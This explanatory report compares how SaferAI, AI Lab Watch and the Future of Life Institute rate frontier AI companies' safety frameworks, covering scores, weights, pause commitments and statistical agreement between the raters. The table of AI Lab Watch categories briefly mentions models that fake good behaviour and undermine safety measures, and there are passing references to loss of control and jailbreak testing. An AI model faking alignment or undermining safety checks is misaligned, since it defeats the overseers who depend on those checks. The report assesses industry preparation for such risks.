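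xAI has the most uneven profile of the five. It matched Google DeepMind in risk identification and in risk analysis and evaluation, then scored 5% in risk treatment, the lowest of all twelve companies. Stelling and colleagues call its account of how an AI model could help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon the best in the industry, because xAI breaks the process into five steps at which it restricts the model's help. On protecting its models from theft, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and it got 0%. Amazon, by contrast, spent nearly three pages on the subject, down to the encryption standards it uses, and got 74%.

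SaferAI ranks Meta just above Google DeepMind. Neither of the other raters puts them in that order. G42's framework, which SaferAI helped write, is in the top three. It did especially well on governance and on security thresholds, where its 90% was the highest score.

None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, and none promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. The median score for assurance processes was 6%, and companies mostly described research they planned to do. Seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

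Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all received 50%, the highest score for pause commitments, though their promises differ considerably. OpenAI committed to halt development at its most serious capability threshold, but did not commit to withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about deployment. Meta promised to stop if its protections failed, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than a competitor's might not count. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were material and unjustifiable. Given the rule on discretionary wording, 50% looks generous for xAI, and readers who care most about pausing will learn more from the clauses than from the scores.

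Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to relax their standards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The researchers object that such clauses make a company's safety standards depend on what the rest of the industry does, so standards could fall everywhere at once without any company breaking its commitments.

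### What the peer ceiling shows

Stelling and colleagues calculate a peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get under the usual weights if it copied the strongest commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic's score.

At least one company has already written down each commitment counted in the ceiling, so its rivals cannot easily call that commitment premature. The strong commitments are also spread across companies, including low-ranked ones. Cohere came last overall but scored highest for ranking risks by severity and likelihood. Naver, second from last, scored 90% for committing to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold.

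Governance has by far the highest ceiling, at 75%, and the largest gap between ceiling and median, at 55 points. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow well-established governance practices from other industries. Appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit, for example, requires no new methods. Risk analysis and evaluation has the lowest ceiling, at 39%, and the smallest gap, at 22 points. Even a company that copied every good idea in this area would fall well short of a full score, probably because some of the methods do not exist yet.

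However, the ceiling combines the best commitments that different companies published in 2025, and no company has shown that it can keep them all together. Amazon can describe its security at length partly because it runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, which a start-up could not simply copy. The ceiling also depends on which companies are in the sample. Adding a company can raise it but never lower it, and it falls if the company with the best commitment on a criterion drops that commitment.

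Measured against the ceiling of what companies have collectively promised, rather than against 100%, Anthropic scores about 63%, Google DeepMind 37% and xAI 30%. The ranking stays the same, but these figures help distinguish commitments a company has left out from practices the whole industry has yet to work out.

### Why every score is low

No company reached 50% in any dimension, and eight of the twelve scored 20% or less overall. SaferAI's criteria are based on a proposal to adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to advanced AI. Stelling and colleagues call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and say that low scores may be natural for such a young field. Campos, SaferAI's chief executive, told Semafor that companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans". An earlier version of the ratings, which SaferAI's researchers presented in *Towards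 Quantitative AI Risk Management*, graded companies out of 5 and also rated them all far below the level defined as strong.

One objection to the comparison with older industries is that aviation and nuclear power improved their safety gradually by learning from accidents, and have decades of records from which to estimate how likely a failure is. An AI company has no such record of how often AI models help start epidemics, so asking it to state its tolerance as a probability may produce a made-up number.

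The researchers think the lack of experience calls for more planning. Some of the harms they worry about could be irreversible or global, leaving little chance to learn from mistakes, and a model's abilities can improve faster than its safeguards. They also argue that regulators and investors may reasonably expect the same assurances from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. A company that never states its risk tolerance still sets one through the protections it chooses, but outsiders then struggle to notice when it becomes more permissive.

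The low scores result from both immature science and companies choosing not to make commitments they could have made. A lack of accident data explains why no company gives a probability of catastrophe. But a developer can test how often jailbreaks succeed against its own model, so the lack of data doesn't explain why no company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards. It doesn't explain the missing audits either.

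On SaferAI's scale, 25% stands for sparse detail and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Anthropic's average of 34% places its framework somewhere between the two on a typical criterion, with a few criteria scoring much higher and many close to zero. The score does not measure the share of its risks that Anthropic has dealt with.

### Companies without a score and frameworks that have changed

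Zhipu and DeepSeek do not appear in the table because neither has published a framework. Zhipu, Mistral, Minimax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute all promised one at the Seoul summit but had not published it by the time of the paper. SaferAI leaves such companies out instead of giving them 0%, which makes the industry look better than it is. If these six companies and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitment, each counted as 0%, the median would drop from 18% to about 10%.

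Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all signed the AI safety commitments of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. This industry pledge, which the Future of Life Institute quotes in its grading sheets for reference, commits signatories to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and regularly run security tests that simulate attacks. Because all three companies signed the same text, it cannot be used to tell whether one manages risk better than the others, and it would give SaferAI's researchers little to score. A missing score means that a company has not explained its risk management in a published framework. Zhipu and DeepSeek may have internal procedures, but this method cannot rate them.

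Three of the five companies with scores have replaced the frameworks that the paper describes. The paper covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company had reached version 3.2 by late April. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions in April 2026. OpenAI and xAI had not replaced theirs when FLI finished collecting evidence in June, so their scores are probably the most up to date.

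Anthropic made the largest change, which included weakening its pause commitment. GovAI reports that the company justified version 3.0 of its policy mainly as a response to a collective action problem, since the level of catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. SaferAI's researchers would presumably take marks off for the weaker pause commitment, but they might add some for external review. The new policy has a section on external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the paper had given the company only 10% for outside verification of its deployment measures and 25% for that of its security. The overall score could rise or fall.

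SaferAI's decision to score one document per company may also have lowered Anthropic's score. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework defines large-scale harm in numbers, including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion of financial damage. xAI used similar figures in its framework and received 50% for its qualitative risk tolerance.

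Some of the paper's findings probably still apply to the revised frameworks. FLI's staff found that Google DeepMind's April 2026 version still distinguished severe harm from lesser harm without describing either in detail, which is close to the criticism behind the company's 10% score on risk tolerance. They also found that Meta's new version still listed specific outcomes for each area of risk, with three for cyberattacks, three for chemical and biological weapons, and now two for loss of control.

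## AI Lab Watch's weighted scorecard

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch alone, listed actions that would make a developer's models safer, then looked for public information on whether each company was taking them. A company could earn points with research papers and test reports, or by giving outside researchers access to its models. SaferAI's researchers, by comparison, read one document per company.

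In an AI Lab Watch post about commitments, he also argued that a company that identifies a good action should generally announce it and show that it is doing it, partly to draw attention to the action. His scorecard fits this view because it gives no credit for precautions that outsiders can't see.

### The 2024 launch and the 2025 rebuild

The first version, which Stein-Perlman labelled a beta, sorted actions under headings such as deployment, training, security, internal governance and alignment research. One action was giving third parties access to models so they could test for dangerous capabilities. When a commenter on the launch post pointed to a press report that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access, Stein-Perlman advised against giving the company much credit. He said the institute had seen only a system with its safety training and filters in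 place, which makes it hard to find out what the underlying model can do.

Other items depended on how much credit to give a promise. A commenter posting as Dan H complained that the scorecard ignored OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, its team for controlling systems more capable than people. Stein-Perlman replied that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and might amount to little by 2027. Dan H had heard from OpenAI employees that the team's share was large enough for others to resent it. Neither could settle the question from public documents, and OpenAI dissolved the team later that month.

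Stein-Perlman had originally wanted to attract public attention, but realised some weeks before the launch that he was not on track to do so. He wrote that a project designed for attention would focus less on existential risk and have a credible organisation behind it, with recognisable experts doing the scoring. He expected somebody else to create one soon. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first index, graded by a panel of experts, before the end of the year.

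The second version of the scorecard appeared on 26 May 2025, according to Stein-Perlman's newsletter archive. It has no category for internal governance, the area in which SaferAI later found Anthropic's biggest advantage over OpenAI, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. In 2024 a commenter described OpenAI and Anthropic as the site's "least-bad options", but Google DeepMind ranks above OpenAI in the rebuilt scorecard. The difference could come from the new criteria as easily as from any change in the companies.

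### Seven categories and their weights

The rebuilt scorecard covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. It did not cover Zhipu, so DeepSeek was the only Chinese company on it. Stein-Perlman grouped the actions into seven categories:

| Category | What a company should do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities or are close to having them, and prepare to check how they behave when the stakes are high | 27% |
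| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures, especially when used inside the company | 21% |
| Boosting safety research | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers with access and mentoring | 14% |
| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop users from causing a catastrophe with a more capable model | 12% |
| Preparation for extreme security | Prepare to protect model weights and code from the most capable attackers | 12% |
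| Risk information sharing | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities, but withhold some research that would make models more capable | 8% |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult | 6% |

Stein-Perlman weighted the categories and the items within them by how important each currently was for safety and how much signal his criteria captured, meaning how much an observer could learn from the available evidence. A very important precaution can still deserve a modest weight if outsiders can learn little about it.

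When the scorecard launched in 2024, Dan H said that Google had better security than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Stein-Perlman agreed. But Stein-Perlman had found no objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture the difference, and he asked readers to suggest some. The 2025 security category does not rank the companies' current defences either, because it covers preparation for an extreme future threat.

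The most complete set of scores survives in a copy of AI Lab Watch dated 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
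| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Stein-Perlman calculated each overall score by multiplying the category scores by their weights and adding the results. Anthropic's 44% in risk assessment, which has a weight of 27%, contributes 0.44 × 27, or 11.9 points. Its research score adds 9.5 points, information sharing 2.8, misuse prevention 1.4, planning 0.8, scheming prevention 0.6 and security 0.4. The total is just under 27.5, which the site shows as 27%. The same calculation gives the other companies' totals to within rounding, but nobody can recalculate FLI's overall scores from its published letter grades.

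The weights are one person's opinion, but they have little effect on the ranking. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have about 26%, Google DeepMind 20%, OpenAI 15%, Meta and xAI 4% each, Microsoft 3% and DeepSeek 1%. The only change would be the tie between Meta and xAI. OpenAI would tie with Google DeepMind if the weight of information sharing rose from 8% to about 23% and the other weights shrank in proportion. Stein-Perlman's choice of categories and his judgement of how well each company did in them matter more than the weights.

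### Where the points came from

Scheming prevention, misuse prevention and security together make up 45 of the 100 available points. Google DeepMind earned the most of these, 2.8, followed by Anthropic with 2.4. The other five companies each earned 1 or less. In Stein-Perlman's judgement, then, no company had seriously begun preparing in these three areas.

His newsletter helps explain the low security scores. According to summaries in the *AI Lab Watch* entry on Reletter, a newsletter directory, he wrote in 2025 that companies' published plans went only as far as what specialists call security levels 3 to 4, which he considered very inadequate for powerful AI. His security category scored companies on whether they were preparing to withstand top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. Microsoft's 0% therefore means he found no sign that it was preparing for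 such an attack, and is little evidence of how well it protects its systems from ordinary criminals.

Anthropic earned 24 of its 27 points in risk assessment, safety research and information sharing, which also account for most of the differences between companies. It led OpenAI by about 10 points, of which 4.3 came from research and 3.2 from risk assessment. Google DeepMind trailed Anthropic in those two categories but scored higher on scheming, security and planning. Its 26% in planning was the highest score in that category, compared with 14% for Anthropic and 0% for OpenAI, but it added only 1.6 points because planning has a weight of 6%.

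Near the bottom of the ranking, one category could decide a company's position. Meta's 28% for safety research provided almost all of its score. xAI had no points for research, and about three-quarters of its total came from information sharing. A low-ranked company could therefore outrank another without doing better at preventing any particular danger. The wide gap between Google DeepMind and Meta is harder to dismiss because Google DeepMind was ahead in all seven categories.

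### Words and numbers

On the site, Stein-Perlman wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". He called the scores and weights largely judgement calls, and warned that the criteria left out some important variables because they are hard to measure. For each cell in the table, readers could open a page describing what the company was doing, and he regarded those descriptions as the main product.

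Some readers thought the presentation worked against this intention. The commenter who asked why the site had so many numbers said its design emphasized scores over information. Stein-Perlman argued that the numbers were better than any existing substitute and conveyed a lot of real information that a more conservative presentation would lose. Someone who had helped design the site defended the numbers as a guide to the text, saying that readers would otherwise face a huge amount of prose and that a category in which companies' scores vary widely is usually a good place to start reading.

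Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown but called it silly "to give a score based on guesswork". He asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Under Stein-Perlman's method, 100% would mean that a company does everything on his list to his satisfaction, though it could still be unsafe because the list leaves things out. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. OpenAI's 37% for safety research has no natural unit, and it shows little except that Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had done less than Anthropic and Google DeepMind and more than Meta. For the same reason, gaps of two or three points between overall scores deserve little weight.

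In the 2024 discussion, a commenter called Linch wondered how much a company's individual actions should count against its incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic did well on the list, but Linch thought their place in the industry was bad for safety, in contrast to AI labs inside large technology companies, which are one source of revenue among many. The seven categories of 2025 don't cover these incentives. They also omit lobbying, which FLI counts. Stein-Perlman did publish pages on companies' policy advocacy, integrity and past commitments, but at least the commitments page did not feed into the scorecard.

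Companies could also send Stein-Perlman corrections. In *Questions for labs*, written about the first version, he thanked Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic for corrections, which included two facts that were not previously public, and updated the site. He had received no substantive corrections from any other company. This may have helped Anthropic a little, though its rivals could have done the same. Stein-Perlman also criticized Anthropic, publishing a post in May 2024 suggesting that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to give people without a financial stake some control over the board, might be powerless.

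### The closing scores

Stein-Perlman kept revising the scorecard over the summer of 2025. In the five categories with the largest weights, a later copy, which includes his closure notice, has these scores:

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 44% | 29% | 34% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 4% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
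| Boosting safety research | 70% | 52% | 35% | 25% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 14% | 4% | 9% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the weights and the scores for information sharing and planning stayed as they were in July, the closing totals would be about 28% for Anthropic, 20% for Google DeepMind, 18% for OpenAI, 5% to 6% for Meta, 4% for xAI, 3% for Microsoft and 1% or 2% for DeepSeek. These estimates fit the 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta that Stelling and colleagues quote from AI Lab Watch.

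xAI's risk assessment score probably rose from 1% to 6% because the company published its final safety framework and first model card in August. The small increase is consistent with Stein-Perlman's opinion of the framework, which he called "dreadful" in his newsletter.

Stein-Perlman explained in an August 2025 post that, until about May, companies had argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. Companies then began to argue that safeguards made the models safe, so the quality of those safeguards mattered much more. OpenAI's score for misuse prevention rose from 5% to 9% and Anthropic's from 12% to 14%, but Google DeepMind's stayed at 4%.

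Soon afterwards, Stein-Perlman wrote that he was no longer maintaining the site as of September 2025, though he might return or hand it over to somebody else. In 2024 he had hoped to find the project an institutional home. His last newsletter, on companies' policy advocacy, came out that September, and his profile on a mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum now describes him as researching donation opportunities. FLI still uses his record of safety research, and his separate criticism of companies' evaluation reports remains relevant, but nobody has updated the scores.

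The scores describe companies as they were in mid-2025, before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their safety frameworks. By July 2026, FLI had found that the largest AI companies were weakening key safety commitments as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

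## How large the gaps are and whether the raters agree

All three raters cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and all three rank Anthropic first and xAI last among these five. This agreement is stronger evidence about the companies if the gaps between their ratings are large and the raters reached their rankings independently.

### Points and distance from a good score

The simplest measure of a gap is the number of points between two companies. In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index of Summer 2026, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, Google DeepMind by 0.65, Meta by 1.34 and xAI by 2.01. The lead over OpenAI is about one step on the grade scale, such as from a C+ to a B-, and the lead over xAI is two full letter grades. In the SaferAI scores that Stelling and colleagues published, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point, Meta by 13, Google DeepMind by 14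 and xAI by 18. In the last complete AI Lab Watch scores, from Stein-Perlman (2025), Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by 6 points, OpenAI by 10, Meta by 22 and xAI by 24.

A lead is easier to judge as a share of the rival's distance from a good score. In the index, OpenAI is 1.72 points below an A, and Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI, which is 22% of that distance. For SaferAI's ratings, the peer ceiling of 54% is a more realistic target than 100%.

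| Rival | Anthropic's lead in the index | Share of the rival's distance to an A | Anthropic's lead in SaferAI's scores | Share of the rival's distance to the peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 22% | 1 point | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.65 | 33% | 14 points | 41% |
| Meta | 1.34 | 50% | 13 points | 39% |
| Z.ai | 1.78 | 57% | No score | No score |
| xAI | 2.01 | 60% | 18 points | 47% |
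| DeepSeek | 2.19 | 62% | No score | No score |

Anthropic's score is exactly halfway between Meta's and an A. But the percentages depend heavily on the target. If the target is a B, Anthropic is 53% of the way there from OpenAI's score. If the target is 100% on SaferAI's ratings, Anthropic is only 21% of the way there from xAI's score and less than 2% of the way from OpenAI's.

FLI's report includes a criticism that companies engage in "safety-washing", advertising their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks. The grades for existential safety fit that criticism, since the top three companies are within one step of each other. According to FLI, all three lack an explicit safety strategy and scored above the rest only because they had done more research and supported outside researchers.

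### Why nobody can calculate the error

A small lead may disappear if different people do the grading. Statisticians usually estimate the error in an average from how much the individual grades differ, but FLI keeps those grades confidential and does not say how many of its seven reviewers graded each domain.

Reviewers choose their own weights, which probably adds to the error, since two people who agree on the facts can still give different grades. For example, FLI lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral among the companies that seek defence partnerships, but says the reviewers explicitly counted such work only against Anthropic.

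An assumed figure for how much reviewers disagree can give a rough idea of the possible error. Suppose five reviewers graded each of six domains, and their grades for a company typically fell 0.7 from the average, the distance from a C to a B-. If reviewers judged each domain independently, the standard error of a company's overall score, meaning its typical distance from the score a much larger panel would give, would be 0.7 divided by the square root of the 30 grades, or 0.13. The standard error of the difference between two companies would be about 0.18, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would be twice the error.

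However, a reviewer who favours Anthropic in one domain may favour it in all of them. In the extreme case, the 30 grades amount to only five separate opinions, and the error in the difference rises to 0.44. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would then be smaller than the error, and its lead over Google DeepMind only 1.5 times the error. Its leads over Meta and xAI would still be about 3 and 4.5 times the error, respectively. This calculation covers disagreement among reviewers but not any mistakes in the evidence FLI gave to all of them.

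FLI could replace these assumptions with data by publishing the grades under labels such as "Reviewer 1". Outsiders could then compare each reviewer's grade for Anthropic with the same person's grade for OpenAI, so differences in strictness between reviewers wouldn't matter. If all seven reviewers preferred Anthropic, the result would be hard to dismiss as luck, since seven coin tosses all come up heads about once in 128 tries. A four-to-three split would be almost no evidence. Outsiders could also remove one reviewer at a time to see whether the ranking depended on a single person, and check whether existential safety had the lowest grades because it had the strictest graders. FLI names its seven panellists, though, so readers might guess who gave which grades, and reviewers might become less blunt.

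Outsiders can at least inspect SaferAI's individual scores. Averaging the four dimension scores without rounding gives Anthropic 34.25% and OpenAI 33.25%. Lowering Anthropic from 50% to 25% on three criteria of average weight would put OpenAI first. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether a passage meets a criterion, particularly when its wording is ambiguous. An independent team could measure how often that happens by scoring the same frameworks without seeing SaferAI's scores.

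Stein-Perlman worked alone, so there is no second scorer to compare him with. His revisions in the summer of 2025 are a rough guide to how much his scores could shift. They seem to have changed the totals of the top three companies by about a point each, and they cut Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI from about four points to two. Some of these changes reflected new evidence, not just error.

### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

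FLI's letter grades show roughly which domains produce Anthropic's lead. This table converts them to grade points and subtracts each rival's score from Anthropic's:

| Domain | Lead over OpenAI | Lead over Google DeepMind | Lead over Meta | Lead over xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Current harms | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
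| Existential safety | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Average of the six | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Lead in the published scores | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1.34 | 2.01 |

The averages differ from the published leads because FLI rounds domain scores down to letters. The gaps of zero are also approximate. FLI says that OpenAI leads in risk assessment and Anthropic in the other five domains, so in the two domains where their letters match, OpenAI is slightly ahead in one and Anthropic in the other.

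Governance accounts for 37% of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, current harms for 26%, information sharing for 22% and safety frameworks for 15%. FLI's governance domain is mostly about whistleblowing. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy and cited an alleged firing. Even the best policies scored close to zero on quality assurance.

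Governance is also decisive in SaferAI's ratings, where it focuses more on decision-making and audits. Anthropic's 14-point lead over OpenAI in governance adds 3.5 points to its overall lead, and its lead in risk treatment adds 0.75. OpenAI makes up 3.25 of those points in risk identification and in risk analysis and evaluation. If SaferAI cut the weight of governance from 25% to about 19% and weighted the other dimensions equally, the two companies would tie.

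Anthropic led OpenAI in AI Lab Watch's 2025 ratings even though they had no governance category, partly because it scored higher on risk assessment. By June 2026, FLI's reviewers rated OpenAI slightly higher on risk assessment. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore depends on which subjects a rater covers and on the date. Anthropic leads xAI in every domain of FLI's index and in three of SaferAI's four dimensions, and the two tie in the fourth, risk analysis and evaluation.

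### Changing the weights in the index

FLI gives the six domains equal weight. Readers who are mainly worried about catastrophes might count only risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety. These domains leave out the benchmarks and product scandals in current harms, and the credit for supporting regulation in information sharing. Based on the letter grades, the seven main companies would score as follows:

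| Company | Average of six domains | Average of the three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.10 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.77 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The top four stay in the same order, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks to 0.13. That is too small to be sure of, because scores with the same letter grade can differ by up to 0.4 of a point at this level. Depending on the unrounded scores, OpenAI could be ahead by about the same amount. Meta remains well behind Google DeepMind.

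On the letter grades, the top four would stay in the same order however the domains were weighted, because Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is at least as high as Meta's. The only exception on the unrounded scores is that OpenAI would come first if risk assessment got almost all the weight.

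The weight given to each category affects the order more among the lower-ranked companies. xAI has better grades than Z.ai for risk assessment and safety frameworks, and they have the same grades for existential safety, governance and information sharing. Z.ai is ahead overall because it got a C- in current harms, where xAI got an F after the reports about sexual images generated by Grok. Readers who think a product scandal reveals a company's attitude to danger will agree with FLI's order, but those who see it as a separate problem may prefer to put xAI fifth.

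### Comparing the rankings

| Company | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for identical to -1 for exactly reversed. It equals 1 - 6S/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. With five companies, n(n² - 1) is 120. The index and SaferAI differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta, by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 - 12/120, or 0.9.

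The index's previous edition makes a fairer comparison with SaferAI's paper because both appeared in December 2025. That edition ranked xAI above Meta. Its ranking differs from SaferAI's by one place for Google DeepMind, two for Meta and one for xAI, which gives a rank correlation of 0.7. AI Lab Watch has a rank correlation of 0.9 with the Summer 2026 index and 0.7 with SaferAI.

A correlation across only five companies is weak evidence that the raters agree. Five companies can be ranked in 120 different orders, of which 5 have a correlation of at least 0.9 with a given ranking and 14 have at least 0.7. A random order would therefore reach 0.9 about 4% of the time and 0.7 about 12% of the time. Small changes in SaferAI's scores could also change the figure of 0.9. If SaferAI had ranked OpenAI one place above Anthropic, the correlation with the Summer 2026 index would be 0.8. If it had instead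 ranked Google DeepMind above Meta, the correlation would be 1. In each pair, SaferAI's scores for the two companies are within about a point of each other.

A rank correlation also ignores the sizes of the gaps, which show a more important disagreement about whether Google DeepMind belongs in the top tier. In the Summer 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are within 0.65 of each other, and Meta is 0.69 below Google DeepMind, so the top three just qualify as a tier. Stein-Perlman's scores produce the same top tier, with a 12-point drop from OpenAI to Meta. In SaferAI's scores, the drop comes after the top two, and Google DeepMind is 13 points below OpenAI, in the lower tier with Meta and xAI.

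Z.ai and DeepSeek add little to the comparison because SaferAI rates neither. FLI and AI Lab Watch both put DeepSeek last among the main companies they cover.

### Why Meta outranks Google DeepMind for SaferAI

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores is about 0.75 of a point before rounding. Meta gains 1.5 points in risk analysis and evaluation, 0.75 in governance and 0.25 in risk identification, but loses 1.75 in risk treatment. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and SaferAI deducts marks for this.

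The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) also praises Meta's framework as the only one with thresholds based on outcomes, but criticises the level at which Meta would act as too high. In the Summer 2026 index, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is smallest in safety frameworks, at one grade step. The lead is more than a full letter grade in information sharing and nearly as large in current harms. FLI's reviewers therefore came closest to SaferAI's view of the two companies in the one domain where both graded the same kind of document.

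Most of Google DeepMind's advantage in the other two ratings comes from evidence that SaferAI does not count. Google DeepMind led Meta by 16 points on AI Lab Watch, and 7.6 of those points came from risk assessment and 3.9 from safety research. SaferAI's ranking shows that Meta wrote a slightly firmer policy in 2025, which is consistent with Stein-Perlman's finding that Google DeepMind had done far more testing and research.

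### Evidence the raters share

The index draws on both of the other ratings, using SaferAI's indicators and evidence for safety frameworks and Stein-Perlman's records for technical safety research. If reviewers weighted the indicators evenly, the safety frameworks domain and the research indicator would together make up about 21% of the overall score.

FLI's reviewers did their own scoring in the Summer 2026 edition, but the grades in an earlier edition may have been less independent of SaferAI's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), an evidence sheet from that July, already lists each company's percentages on weighted criteria that appear to be SaferAI's. For having an executive risk officer, it gives Anthropic 75% and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 0%, the same scores SaferAI's researchers gave in December. Reviewers who saw these numbers may have anchored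 their grades to them.

Stelling and colleagues, in turn, cite AI Lab Watch's observation that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. The company removed those thresholds from the final version.

The shared material does not explain the overall ranking. The five companies stay in the same order in the Summer 2026 index if the safety frameworks domain is removed, and also if both it and existential safety are removed. FLI's reviewers had SaferAI's evidence but still put Google DeepMind above Meta on safety frameworks, so they did not simply copy SaferAI's conclusions.

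Besides exchanging material, the raters all rely mainly on what companies publish, so a company that documents its work thoroughly has an advantage with each of them. They also worry about similar things. Axios points out that several of FLI's panellists share significant concerns about advanced AI. Stein-Perlman wrote on his site that he feared future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and SaferAI concentrates on catastrophic risks. Somebody who cared most about discrimination or copyright might rank the companies differently, and would learn very little from agreement among these three raters.

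### Checks from outside

Other groups have scored some of the same companies. In October 2023, before any of the three ratings existed, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six companies' policies with 42 practices that the British government had just recommended (*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*). At least two of the 15 researchers independently scored each item, giving 2 points if a company met the practice, 1 if it possibly did and 0 if it did not. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

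This puts the four companies that also appear in the main comparison in the same order as AI Lab Watch. Google DeepMind leads OpenAI by one point out of a possible 84, which is too small to be meaningful, and trails Anthropic by about six. Anthropic had already published its Responsible Scaling Policy, while Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft lost most of their points because they had not yet published an equivalent. Meta lost points on model security and preventing misuse, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues linked to its releasing model weights openly.

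The 2023 review is more independent than AI Lab Watch in one respect, since the government chose the criteria. But Stein-Perlman was one of its authors, and it also relied on companies' descriptions of themselves. Anthropic seems to have lost points by misunderstanding a question about training data, which shows how much such scores depend on companies' written answers.

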